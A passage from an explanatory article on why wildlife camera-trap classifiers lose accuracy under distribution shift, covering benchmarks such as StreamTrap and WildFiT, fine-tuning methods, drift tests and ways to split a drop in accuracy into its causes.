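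SpeciesNet reached 53.0% on the same images, but much of the difference comes from the scoring. The model named a species in only 57% of the images, and was right in nearly 94% of those. In another 32% it gave a correct but broader answer, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, so it was correct at some level of detail in about 85% of the images. A broad answer may be enough for sorting a survey, but it doesn't help rangers who want an alert when a particular species appears.

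Regional images alone did not produce the high accuracy. Fergus trained two single-stage detectors, which find and name animals in one step, on the same regional data, and they reached 55.6% and 54.7%. Both found no animal in about a quarter of the images, compared with 1.6% for the two-stage model. When they found an animal, they named it correctly 72% of the time. If they had found as many animals as MegaDetector and still named 72% of them correctly, they would have reached about 71%, so worse naming accounts for more than half of the gap between them and the two-stage model.

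Fergus attributes the difference to the architecture, since all three models used the same regional data. But MegaDetector had already been trained on millions of images from many projects, and the two-stage model's classifier also started from much broader training. The comparison cannot separate the effect of this earlier training from that of the two-step design. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that a regional model should avoid data from elsewhere, because the best model depended heavily on such data.

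Fergus used at most 1,000 test images of each class from each project, which made the class frequencies more even than in real use. Accuracy on a site's natural mix could therefore be higher or lower. The test also covered only 26 of the 33 kinds of animal. The two-stage model takes about three seconds per image on eight processor threads, compared with less than one second for the single-stage detectors. That still allows 19 images a minute, which Fergus considers enough for a typical network of cameras.

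### New labels bring new errors

A regional model that can choose from more species labels can make more kinds of mistakes. The older version of Fergus's UK model labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species with no pictures in the test set. The version based on the newer DeepFaune reduced this to 126, but it also wrongly labelled 242 images as muntjac, another kind of deer, and missed all three real muntjac pictures.

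Fergus balanced the species during training, so the model learned to treat fallow deer and roe deer as about equally likely. At a site without fallow deer, using a local species list would probably correct many of the cases where the model mistakes roe deer for fallow deer. If fallow deer might pass through, adjusting the predictions for local species frequencies would be safer.

Other errors came from the detector, which runs before the classifier. MegaDetector detected something in 848 of the 2,857 empty images (30%), and the classifier could not reject these detections because it had no "empty" label. Both versions of the UK model therefore labelled all 848 images as animals, most often as cats in the older version. The original DeepFaune, which uses a different detector, labelled 11% of the empty images as animals. A site with many empty images would get many false animal records. Fergus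 suggests including difficult empty images when training the detector, or giving the classifier an "empty" class.

Rare animals remained the most serious problem. On new crops from its training sites, the UK model separated red and grey squirrels almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.99 for each. But both versions labelled all three red squirrel pictures from MammalWeb as grey. Three pictures from one sequence are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but they show that a high score at its training sites doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise the same species elsewhere.

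This mistake would matter if the classifier controlled a trap or a feeder that gives contraceptive bait to grey squirrels. Mistaking a red squirrel for a grey one could harm a protected animal, whereas the opposite error would only miss one grey squirrel. Fergus recommends that such a device act only when the classifier is highly confident, and that its operators first test the classifier on local pictures of the species the device must not harm. Because fine-tuning requires few resources, they could also add red squirrels from the site to the training set, if they can get enough pictures of them.

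## Keeping a model accurate at one site as seasons change

A model specialised for one site goes out of date even if nobody moves the camera. Grass grows up in front of the lens, leaves fall and let in more light, and snow turns a dark background white. Migrating species arrive and leave. Images from a fixed camera can therefore show both appearance shift and label shift from one month to the next.

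New labels may not solve this, because the team can label only the animals that passed the camera. A month of work might yield 300 pictures of deer, 12 of foxes and none of badgers.

*In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation* (Rastikerdar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss of accuracy over time at three cameras in the Serengeti. The small network it tested was trained on pictures from 154 other locations plus the beginning of each camera's own record. Between the first third of the record and the last, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 52.1% at one camera, from 87.9% to 63.8% at another and from 67.9% to 59.2% at the third. The mix of species may have changed along with the scenery, so these figures don't show how much of the loss each caused.

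### The StreamTrap benchmark

In the StreamTrap benchmark, Jeon and colleagues train a model on each camera's past images and test it on the camera's next interval. The 546 cameras come from 17 collections in LILA BC, a public archive of ecological images. An interval lasts 30 days, or longer if the camera took fewer than 200 usable images in that time. The researchers split each interval into training and test sets, keeping images from the same burst in the same set and giving each species an equal number of test images. A model's score is its class-averaged recall, averaged over the test intervals.

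The classifier takes image crops of animals detected by MegaDetector, with each box enlarged by half to keep some background. It also receives a list of the species expected at the camera. The main tests leave out any species with fewer than 10 images in an interval.

Cameras needed more than 1,000 usable images spanning at least six months to qualify, which excluded 89% of those in the source collections. Three-fifths of the remaining cameras are in the Serengeti or New Zealand. The results therefore apply best to cameras that take many images in places like these.

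### Fine-tuning can make a good model worse

The starting model is BioCLIP 2, a foundation model that was trained on biological images and can name over 800,000 species. Used zero-shot, it averaged 84.3% over all the cameras, compared with 72.3% for CLIP. It exceeded 90% at 161 cameras, where a team may need no training, but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162.

Jeon and colleagues chose 20 cameras with a wide range of zero-shot scores and fine-tuned BioCLIP 2 on each. Naive fine-tuning adjusts the whole network with the ordinary loss. The improved method combines balanced softmax, which corrects for class frequencies during training, with low-rank adaptation, which limits how much the network can change.

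| Model | Average score at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.8% |
| Naive fine-tuning on past intervals | 53.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on past intervals | 82.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on all intervals | 90.4% |

Naive fine-tuning lowered the score by 22.6 points, even though the model could train on every past label from its own site. The improved method scored below zero-shot at five of the 20 cameras, although Jeon and colleagues write that it consistently beats zero-shot. At four of those five, the zero-shot score was already above 84%. The eight cameras with zero-shot scores of about 70% or less gained 16 points on average, while the other twelve together gained almost nothing. Fine-tuning on a site's own labels is therefore much more promising where the original model is weak.

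On the project's website, Jeon and colleagues give averages from an earlier selection of 20 cameras: 81.9% zero-shot, 67.9% after naive fine-tuning, 84.8% with the improved method and 88.8% with data from all intervals. The order is the same, and the improved method again fell below zero-shot at five cameras.

Class-averaged recall can drop after naive fine-tuning even when the model labels more pictures correctly overall. Suppose deer, foxes and badgers make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the pictures at a site, and a zero-shot model recognises 75% of each. After naive fine-tuning, it recognises 95% of deer, 40% of foxes and 5% of badgers. Its class-averaged recall falls from 75% to 47%, but its accuracy on the site's natural mix rises from 75% to 89%. A team that only needs deer counts might prefer the fine-tuned model.

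### Imbalance or change over time?

Naive fine-tuning could fail because the next interval differs from the past, or because the training images are too few and uneven. To separate these explanations, Jeon and colleagues trained an "oracle" model, so called because no team could have labels from the future, on the training images from all of a camera's intervals. They then tested it on held-out images from the same intervals. With naive fine-tuning, even the oracle did worse than zero-shot at 214 of the 546 cameras, so change over time cannot be the only cause.

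Class imbalance may be another difficulty. On average, the two most common species at a camera account for about 71% of its images. Those two have about 4,500 images between them, compared with about 49 for the two rarest.

To measure how much the mix of species changes, the researchers use the L1 distance between class frequencies, which also measured label shift between cities. They average it over each pair of consecutive intervals:

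$$\text{TCDS} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{n-1}}{n-1} \qquad\text{where}\qquad d_j = \sum_y |P_{j+1}(y) - P_j(y)|$$

Here n is the number of intervals, $P_j(y)$ is the share of class y in interval j, and TCDS stands for temporal class distribution shift. Suppose the shares of deer, foxes and badgers are 60%, 30% and 10% in May and 20%, 50% and 30% in June. With these two intervals, the measure is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. If July has the same mix as June, the average falls to 0.4. The benchmark's two example cameras, one with strong change and one with weak, have values of 0.77 and 0.12.

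TCDS measures only label shift, so it is zero if snow covers the site but the mix of species stays the same. It can also be high by chance, because one herd of zebras lingering in front of the camera could account for half the images in an interval of 200.

The 8.2-point gap between the improved model and the oracle is also only partly due to change over time. The oracle trains on more images than a model limited to the past, including images of species that had not yet appeared. Its training and test images can be more alike, because two bursts of the same herd, taken minutes apart, can be split between the two sets.

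### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in a foundation model. With a few dozen pictures of some species, it can fit those pictures by overwriting features that the model learned from millions of others. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and adds a small trainable correction. If W is one of the network's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

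$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024, full fine-tuning adjusts 1,048,576 numbers. With r set to 8, as in StreamTrap, B and A together have 16,384, or 1.6% as many. The correction can alter the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions, so the network keeps most of its original behaviour. Jeon and colleagues add these corrections to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image.

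In a comparison of training methods on 20 cameras, using data from all intervals, naive fine-tuning scored 85.9%. Balanced softmax alone scored 85.1% and LoRA alone 86.0%, but the two together reached 90.3%. A plausible explanation is that each method fixes only one of two problems, with balanced softmax removing the bias towards common species and LoRA limiting how much the network memorises its few pictures of rare ones. Another restricted form of fine-tuning, which adds trainable inputs to each layer of the network, scored only 76.6% with the ordinary loss.

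With both changes, the oracle beat zero-shot at 474 of the 546 cameras, up from 332. According to the paper, these counts are for the oracles, so they don't show how often a real team would benefit. The project's website, however, lists them beside the models trained only on past intervals.

The improved oracle still failed at 72 cameras, usually by 5 points or less. The researchers link most of the larger losses to blurred or badly exposed pictures, which can harm fine-tuning. They attribute the losses of more than 10 points, which occurred at six cameras, to differences between the training and test images, such as training mostly on daytime images and testing mostly on nighttime ones. When there are few bursts, keeping each one together can produce such a split by chance.

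### What the species list is worth

The main results assume that the team knows which species to expect and that none is very rare. Jeon and colleagues relaxed each assumption at ten randomly chosen cameras. In one test, the model had to choose from all 1,096 labels in the benchmark. In the other, the test set, but not the training set, also included species with fewer than 10 images in an interval.

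| Model | Known list | All 1,096 labels | Known list, with very rare species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.5% | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| Improved fine-tuning, past intervals | 83.7% | 76.7% | 73.4% |
| Improved fine-tuning, all intervals | 88.3% | 86.1% | 66.8% |

Fine-tuning on past intervals gained 39 points without the species list but only about one point with it. Much of what the model learned from fine-tuning was evidently which species live at the site, and a team can often supply this without labelling any pictures. Zero-shot BioCLIP 2 with the list scored higher than the fine-tuned model without it.

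When very rare species were included, the oracle scored 6.3 points below zero-shot, while the model trained on past intervals roughly matched zero-shot. Jeon and colleagues suggest that training on all the intervals overfits the model to the common species and makes it worse at recognising others. A team looking for an endangered species that rarely visits the site therefore has little reason to expect fine-tuning on the site's common animals to help.

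### Three corrections that rely on future labels

The researchers tested three ways to improve a model after fine-tuning. The first adds a constant γ to the logits of classes that were absent or rare in the training images. If the badger logit is 1.2 below the deer logit on a picture of a badger, a γ of 1.5 puts badger ahead of deer. Unlike logit adjustment, this method can also be applied to a species with no training pictures. But if γ is too large, the model will start labelling deer as badgers.

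Weight interpolation instead moves the fine-tuned model part of the way back to the original. If θ stands for the original parameters and θ′ for the fine-tuned ones, the new parameters are

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta'$$

with α between 0 and 1. With LoRA, this simply shrinks the correction, since the interpolated matrix is $W + (1-\alpha)BA$. Setting α to 0.25 keeps three-quarters of the change that the model learned at the site.

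A team can also keep its past models and choose among them for each new interval. The model from the end of last winter might suit this winter better than the one from this past autumn. Both trained on last winter's pictures, but those pictures made up a larger share of the winter model's training set.

Jeon and colleagues tried these corrections on 50 more cameras, selected because the oracle beat zero-shot there.

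| Model | Average score at 50 cameras |
|---|---|
| Improved fine-tuning, past intervals | 79.8% |
| With a constant added for absent and rare classes | 83.7% |
| With weight interpolation | 83.2% |
| With the best past or current model | 86.1% |
| With the best of the three corrections at each camera | 86.7% |
| Improved fine-tuning, all intervals | 87.0% |

All of these gains relied on future labels. The researchers chose the γ and α that gave the highest test scores, and the past model that did best on test images from the next interval. The gains are therefore upper limits for each correction, and a team without those labels would gain less.

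Picking the best of several models raises the score even when the models are equally good. If ten models had independent scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 4.6 points above their average. Models from the same camera make many of the same mistakes, so chance probably adds less than that here, but it could account for some of the 6.3 points gained by choosing among past models.

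A team could instead choose γ and α using its most recent labelled interval, but that would work only if the next interval were similar. Jeon and colleagues leave the choice of settings as an open problem.

### Deciding when to update

Before labelling anything, a team might use the zero-shot model's average confidence on its site's pictures to judge whether the model is good enough. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its top answer. In their paper, Jeon and colleagues report a moderate correlation between this average and the zero-shot score, with many exceptions. On their website, they call the correlation weak but give it as r = 0.907. A correlation that high would account for about 82% of the variation between cameras, so either the number or the description is probably wrong. Labelling a small random sample of pictures would be a more direct check of the model.

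Once a model has adapted to a site, the team might be able to stop updating it. The researchers tested this at eight cameras with records of more than a year, freezing the model after a set share of the intervals and testing it on all later ones. The zero-shot model scored 76.2%, while the frozen model scored 73.1% when updates stopped after a quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three-quarters. The 84.9% reported for the full record presumably comes from a model they kept updating, since no later images would remain to test a model frozen at the end.

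These figures suggest that an early version can be worse than no fine-tuning and that later updates help. But each model was tested on a different set of later intervals, so some of the rise could come from easier months near the end of the records. *Continually Adapt or Not (CAN)?* concludes that updates are generally necessary but may become less frequent over time. This is weak confirmation because the paper also uses 546 cameras from the same 17 collections.

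Jeon and colleagues also tested whether a team could tell in advance which updates would help. At each interval, the team can either label the new pictures and retrain the model or keep using the old one. The researchers sampled decisions from 80 cameras so that updating was better in half the cases and skipping the update was better in the other half.

Choosing wrongly between updating the model and skipping the update led to much lower scores. Where updating was better, the new model scored 89.6% on the next interval and the old one 64.6%. Where skipping was better, the old model scored 86.2% and the new one 65.3%. Sorting the cases by their outcome exaggerates these gaps somewhat, because chance differences in the test scores also affect which choice counts as better.

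One simple rule updated the model when its average confidence on the new pictures fell below a threshold. Another updated it when the CLIP features of the new pictures were far from those of the labelled ones. Both rules made the right choice only 47–48% of the time. They averaged scores of 75.9% and 76.4%, compared with 77.4% for random decisions and 87.8% for always choosing correctly. One reason may be that a large change in the pictures shows that the old model could be inaccurate, but not that the new labels are good enough to improve it. An unusual month with three species might trigger an update that makes the model worse at recognising the other ten.

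The sample contained equal numbers of both cases by design, so it doesn't show how often updating helps in practice. The study also treats labelling, retraining and switching to the new model as a single decision, but a team that has already labelled a month of pictures can train a new model and still keep the old one in use.

### Fine-tuning on the camera itself

Many cameras are in places that have no network and that nobody can visit every month. WildFiT, built by Rastikerdar and colleagues, updates the model on a small computer attached to the camera, without new labels. It relies on pictures of the empty background, which a fixed camera collects all the time, while pictures of animals are scarce.

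Before deployment, the team cuts animals out of its labelled training pictures and stores the cut-outs on the device. WildFiT then pastes them onto recent backgrounds to create new training pictures. It keeps each animal near its original position in the frame, pastes several at once for herd species such as zebras, and puts nocturnal animals on night backgrounds. These three rules together raised average accuracy at 27 Serengeti locations from 82.9% to 86.9%.

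WildFiT uses a statistical test on the pixels to compare each new background with a recent one from the same time of day. After every 100 predictions, it also checks whether the mix of predicted species has changed since the last update. If either check detects a change, WildFiT tests the current model on images made by pasting cut-outs kept out of training onto recent backgrounds, and fine-tunes the model only if its estimated accuracy has fallen. In tests that varied only the backgrounds or only the class frequencies, the system needed up to 50% fewer updates than fine-tuning at regular intervals, with accuracy up to 1.5 points higher.

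Rastikerdar and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions on two seasons of Serengeti pictures and one collection from Enonkishu in Kenya. The table shows plain accuracy, averaged over the test locations.

| Method | Serengeti, season 1 | Serengeti, season 4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the model's own labels | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
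| Pasted animals, one update | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Pasted animals, updates for new backgrounds | 91.1% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
| Full system | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

Fine-tuning on correct labels did badly because the animals that happened to pass the camera were a poor sample of the species that came later, which is much the same reason naive fine-tuning did badly in StreamTrap. WildFiT, by contrast, could use stored cut-outs of every species. Most of the benefit of repeated updates came from new backgrounds, and reacting to changes in the mix of species added less than two points.

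The energy use is low enough for a battery. Processing 37 days of pictures took 11.2 watt-hours, about the capacity of three AA batteries. This averages 13 milliwatts, so the computer must be asleep or switched off nearly all the time. One training step on 32 pictures took about 2 seconds on the fastest device tested and 68 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

WildFiT's results are not directly comparable with StreamTrap's. WildFiT uses a small network on whole images, where the background has more influence than in StreamTrap's crops. Cropping the animals might therefore have prevented some of the accuracy losses that WildFiT reverses. The WildFiT study also didn't compare the system with a large model such as BioCLIP 2.

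Pasting old cut-outs onto new backgrounds assumes that the animals look the same all year. If the stored deer are all in summer coats, the pasted pictures contain no winter coats, and the check before each update will miss the resulting errors because its test pictures have the same gap. The trigger based on predicted species can also respond to an increase in errors as if the animals present had changed. The device has no cut-outs of species missing from the original collection, so someone still has to label and add pictures when a new species arrives.

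## Telling the failures apart and choosing a remedy

Researchers define these failures differently. Yang and colleagues count class imbalance as a type of subpopulation shift, along with attributes that never occur in training. Koh and colleagues reserve the term for changes in the proportions of domains already in the training set, and treat new cameras as a separate problem, domain generalisation. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, classify subpopulation shift as a case of covariate shift, because a different mix of patients changes the images. Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *DataS^3*, list covariate shift, subpopulation shift and long-tailed labels side by side.

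Inconsistent terms and definitions add to the confusion. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists "target shift", "prior shift" and "global drift" among other names for label shift. The definition of label shift given by Roschewitz and colleagues includes an unchanged $P(y|x)$, which is the condition for covariate shift, although their method depends on $P(x|y)$ staying the same.

### One new camera can fit every description

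Suppose a team moves a camera from a forest to a frosty slope. The training set has no pictures from the slope, so this is domain generalisation. Deer look different against frost, which is appearance shift, and if a zoologist would still label any given picture the same way, it is also covariate shift. Half of the pictures are now taken at night, up from a tenth, which is subpopulation shift. Badgers are more common than in the forest, which is label shift, and the training set has only a dozen pictures of them because its labels are long-tailed.

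Under their strict definitions, these terms cannot all apply. Covariate shift requires the probability of each label given the image to stay the same, and label shift requires the distribution of images within each class to stay the same. Both have probably changed on this slope.

Distinctions between failures are worth keeping only if they change what the team should do. One such distinction is whether the training set contains any pictures like the new ones. If it has some frosty pictures, the team can give them more weight or retrain the last layer on a balanced set. Otherwise, the team has to collect some or crop out the background. Koh and colleagues distinguish subpopulation shift from domain generalisation in the same way, which is a good reason to prefer their definition to the broader one.

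The remedy also depends on whether the best answer for a given picture has changed, for instance because elk have largely replaced deer. If it has, more training on forest pictures won't help, because the model would learn the old answer from them. The team needs local class frequencies or local labels.

When a class scores badly, the team also needs to know whether the cause is bias or a shortage of examples, because logit adjustment can correct only the bias.

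The team can call an increase in night pictures either covariate shift or subpopulation shift, and the choice matters little. "Subpopulation shift" mainly adds that someone knows which pictures were taken at night, and so can weight them or report accuracy on them separately.

### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

A team generally can't diagnose a new site without labelling any images, as a small example shows. Suppose that every picture shows either a deer or a bobcat, and that the only visible feature is whether the animal looks brown or grey. Half of the animals look brown at the old site, and 62% do at the new one. At least three explanations could account for this increase.

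| Site and explanation | Share of deer | Deer that look brown | Bobcats that look brown | Chance that a brown animal is a deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old site | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| New site, more deer (label shift) | 70% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| New site, browner bobcats (appearance shift) | 50% | 80% | 44% | 65% |
| New site, same answer for each picture (covariate shift) | 57% | 87% | 29% | 80% |

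All three cases give exactly 62% brown animals, so no number of unlabelled pictures could tell them apart, but they need different remedies. Correcting the class priors to 70% deer is right if there are more deer. If the bobcats have become browner, the same correction raises the estimated probability that a brown animal is a deer to 90%, when the true figure is 65%.

The example works because unlabelled images reveal only $P(x)$. Any $P(y|x)$ forms a valid joint distribution with that $P(x)$, so ruling out any version of $P(y|x)$ requires something other than the images.

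Unlabelled pictures can sometimes show that label shift is not the whole explanation. If each species looks as it did before, the share of brown animals must lie between 20% (all bobcats) and 80% (all deer). A share of 90% would mean that appearance had changed too. Such contradictions are easier to find in real images, which have many more features than colour. For example, if the earlier images all showed a green forest, a change in the proportions of deer and bobcats could not explain frost in the new ones.

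### What drift tests can detect

A drift test compares recent pictures with a reference set from a period when the classifier worked well and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Roschewitz and colleagues compared two kinds of drift test on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina.

The output test compares the distribution of the classifier's predicted probabilities for each class between the two sets. The feature test passes the images through another network and uses its features to check whether images within each set resemble each other more than they resemble images in the other set. The networks that worked best for this were trained without labels, so their features were not limited to what one diagnosis requires. A network trained this way on everyday photographs did as well as ones trained on medical images, and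 sometimes better.

The feature tests and the output test had different weaknesses. With 1,000 images, the feature tests detected fewer than half of the changes in disease prevalence. The output test detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among X-ray patients. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, whereas feature tests using trained networks detected at least 80%. Running both kinds of test together on 1,000 images detected more than 80% of changes of nearly every kind, and the false alarm rate mostly stayed near the intended 5%.

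Roschewitz and colleagues then tried to identify the cause of the shift. Their procedure assumes label shift, estimates the new class frequencies, and resamples the reference set to match them. If the features no longer differ, it attributes the change to class frequencies. If they still differ, the images must have changed, and the output test shows whether the class frequencies changed as well. With 1,000 images, the procedure correctly identified changes in class frequency 95% of the time and mixed changes 85%. With 500 images, it identified scanner changes 89% of the time.

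These results are consistent with the example of the brown and grey animals. There, the procedure would estimate 70% deer, resample the reference set to match, find 62% brown animals in both sets and attribute the difference to class frequencies, whichever explanation was true. The procedure succeeds when a change in appearance has effects that no change in class frequencies could produce, as a different scanner usually does. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that a change in image characteristics can affect a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease prevalence.

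Shifts are also harder to identify in camera-trap images than in these tests. The medical tasks had two to four classes, and the researchers created each shift by resampling large collections. iWildCam has 182 labels, so the combined test makes 183 comparisons. With the usual correction for multiple comparisons, each needs a p-value below about 0.0003 to count as significant, so a change in one rare species could easily go unnoticed.

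Bursts cause the opposite problem because the tests treat pictures as independent, so ten frames of one fox look like strong evidence of more foxes. Roschewitz and colleagues kept the four images from each mammography exam together when they shuffled the data to calculate p-values, and a wildlife team should keep the frames of each burst together in the same way.

A drift alarm can go off when accuracy has not fallen. For example, a feature test will detect fresh snow even if the classifier handles snow well. An alarm is therefore a reason to label some pictures and measure accuracy before applying a remedy.

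### What labels and group records add

A small random sample of labelled pictures from the new site directly measures accuracy and the class mix there, without any assumption about what has changed. It also measures recall for common species, but gives very little information about rare ones. If one picture in 200 shows a badger, a sample of 300 should contain only one or two. Even ten badgers, all correctly identified, would be weak evidence of high recall, since a classifier with a recall of 75% would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

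The team can look for more badgers by checking every picture that the classifier labels "badger", but this measures only precision, because it misses the badgers labelled as something else. To estimate recall, the team also has to check a random sample of the other pictures and weight the results to account for the sampling.

Labeling early is probably worthwhile. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes a method for determining when to request labels from a person as new images arrive. On most test streams, the method requested more labels near the beginning, which the paper attributes to the model fitting new images worst when it first encounters them. This pattern alone doesn't show that early labels are more useful than later ones, which would require a direct comparison.

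Breaking the results down by group can show that a classifier performs as well as before within each group, even though its overall accuracy has fallen. If its recall by day and by night is unchanged but night pictures have become more common, the cause is subpopulation shift. The camera records the time of each picture, so the team can count night pictures without labelling any. The team needs labels only to measure accuracy within each group.

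Such records cover only the attributes that someone chose to store. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that tracking patient records alone cannot detect a change in how common a disease is. Timestamps won't reveal that a new camera points at a rock face or that elk have replaced deer.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Once a team has labelled pictures from both sites, it can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from each cause, for example in a classifier that distinguishes deer from bobcats.

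| Site | Deer | Bobcats | Recall, deer | Recall, bobcats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 20% | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| New | 40% | 60% | 90% | 50% | 66% |

Accuracy fell by 22 points. To see what the change in the class mix would have done by itself, combine the new mix with the old recalls. This gives 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%, so the mix accounts for 14 points. The fall in recall, which under pure label shift would not have happened, accounts for the remaining 8. In symbols, with $\pi_y$ for the share of class y, $r_y$ for its recall and a prime for the new site,

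$$A' - A = \sum_y (\pi'_y - \pi_y)\,r_y + \sum_y \pi'_y\,(r'_y - r_y)$$

The team could just as well change the recalls first. The new recalls with the old mix give 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, so in this order the recalls account for 6 points and the mix for 16. The two orders differ by 2 points because bobcats became both more common and harder to recognise, and that joint effect is counted under whichever factor is changed last.

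*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces this kind of calculation to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since the 1970s. It splits a gap between two groups, such as a difference in average pay, into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to different outcomes for people with the same characteristics.

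Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, remove the dependence on order by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the factor's Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain fairly among players. Here it is 15 points for the mix and 7 for the recalls. Each added factor doubles the number of combinations to evaluate, so the researchers use approximations for long lists.

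Zhang and colleagues evaluate a combination that no real site has by weighting the old test pictures. In the example, deer pictures get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and bobcat pictures get 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted accuracy at the old site is again 74%. For complicated inputs, they estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old data from new. Like any importance weighting, this fails for pictures that could not have occurred at the old site.

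*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with that limitation by comparing the two sites on a shared distribution of inputs. It measures the change in loss from the old inputs to the shared ones, then the difference between the old and new losses on the shared inputs, and finally the change from the shared inputs to the new ones. The middle step measures the effect of a change in $P(y|x)$, and the other two measure the effect of a change in $P(x)$. Frosty pictures with no counterpart at the old site would count towards the change in $P(x)$.

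This method splits the joint distribution into $P(x)$ and $P(y|x)$, whereas the deer and bobcat calculation splits it into $P(y)$ and $P(x|y)$. The two can therefore attribute the same drop to different causes and both be correct. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a predictor's loss rises by the same amount whether the inputs or the outcomes shift. They conclude that attribution requires knowing how the data arise. In wildlife images, the animal determines what the picture shows, so it makes sense to start with the class mix, $P(y)$.

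Even a correct attribution depends on how finely the team divides the pictures. Suppose the classifier recognises 70% of bobcats by day and 40% at night, at both sites. If a third of the bobcat pictures at the old site and two-thirds at the new one were taken at night, bobcat recall falls from 60% to 50% even though the bobcats look no different. Of the 8 points attributed to recall, 6 would then come from the higher proportion of night pictures.

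Some of the drop may also occur because the new site is harder. Even a classifier trained there would miss animals in fog. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a shift by testing two models on the same new data, one trained without data from the new places and one trained with some. In their task of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, accuracy on the test fields was 49.6% without such data and 63.3% with it. So nearly 14 points of the error came from the shift rather than from dense or otherwise difficult wheat. The same check at a camera trap requires enough labels from that site to train on some and test on the rest.

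Sampling error limits how finely a team can break down a drop in accuracy. Of 300 random pictures from the new site, about 120 would show deer and 180 bobcats, giving standard errors of about 2.7 points for deer recall and 3.7 for bobcat recall. The 40-point change in the mix would be unmistakable and the 10-point fall in bobcat recall fairly clear, but the 5-point fall in deer recall could easily be chance.

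Prior correction may recover less than the 14 points attributed to the mix. The mix lowers accuracy because bobcats are harder to recognise and are now more common. Prior correction makes the classifier label more pictures "bobcat", which raises bobcat recall but lowers deer recall. If deer recall became 80% and bobcat recall 70%, accuracy would rise from 66% to 74%. The rest of the loss would remain until the classifier became better at telling the two species apart.

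### Reweighting when the backgrounds have changed

A remedy for the wrong failure sometimes has no effect. Yang and colleagues tested class weights on two datasets whose test images contain something absent from training: altered backgrounds in ImageNetBG and unfamiliar subtypes of each kind of animal in Living17. Worst-group accuracy was 76.8% on ImageNetBG and 27.7% on Living17, the same as with ordinary training. The paper reports no class imbalance in either dataset, so the class weights must all have been equal and could not have changed the results.

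In a third dataset, NICO++, some classes are rare and some combinations of object and setting are absent from training. Class weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 35.0% to 25.0%. But several methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in every run, which suggests that the worst group has only a few test images, so the drop is weak evidence that class weights do harm.

A method can suit one failure and not another. In Koh and colleagues' benchmark, group DRO lowered macro F1 at new iWildCam cameras but raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0% in a task of recognising abusive online comments, where all the groups occur in training.

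Methods designed for new domains did not reliably help at new cameras either. CORAL, which pushes a network towards features with similar statistics at every training camera, raised macro F1 at new cameras from 31.0% to 32.8%. IRM, which penalises features that would need a different last layer at each camera, lowered it from 31.0% to 15.1%. Both methods are meant to discourage reliance on the background, but matching feature statistics across cameras may be the wrong goal when each camera photographs a different mix of species.

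### Test-time adaptation when the class mix has changed

Test-time adaptation adjusts a classifier during use, on unlabelled pictures. One of the simplest methods changes a standard component of image networks called batch normalisation. For each internal feature h, this component calculates

$$\gamma\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images, and γ and β are learned constants. Test-time normalisation replaces μ and σ with values from the current batch of pictures. If fog lowers a feature by the same amount in every picture, the new mean removes the effect exactly.

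The method fails when the mean has changed because the mix of animals has changed. Suppose a feature for stripes is 10 in zebra pictures and 0 in all others, and a tenth of the training pictures show zebras, so the training mean μ is 1. A zebra normally scores 9 after the subtraction. If a herd fills a whole batch, the batch mean is 10, and subtracting it gives every zebra a score of 0, which removes the evidence that the pictures show zebras.

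Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, 2024) measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With batches of 500 pictures from a single class, test-time normalisation lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 19.9%, although the pictures looked just like those in training. On heavily corrupted pictures, where the method is meant to help, it lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 17.0%.

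Most of the damage came from the later layers, whose features are closely tied to particular classes. Vianna and colleagues therefore adapt mainly the early layers and leave the most class-sensitive features unchanged. On single-class batches, this version lost 8.0 points on clean pictures and gained 3.8 on the most corrupted ones.

A moderate change in class frequencies did much less harm. When the researchers moved a liver-disease classifier to another hospital's ultrasound images, the share of diseased livers fell from 84% to 69%, and most adaptation methods, including test-time normalisation, did at least as well as the unadapted classifier. Camera traps can be closer to the extreme case, because one herd may fill hundreds of consecutive frames.

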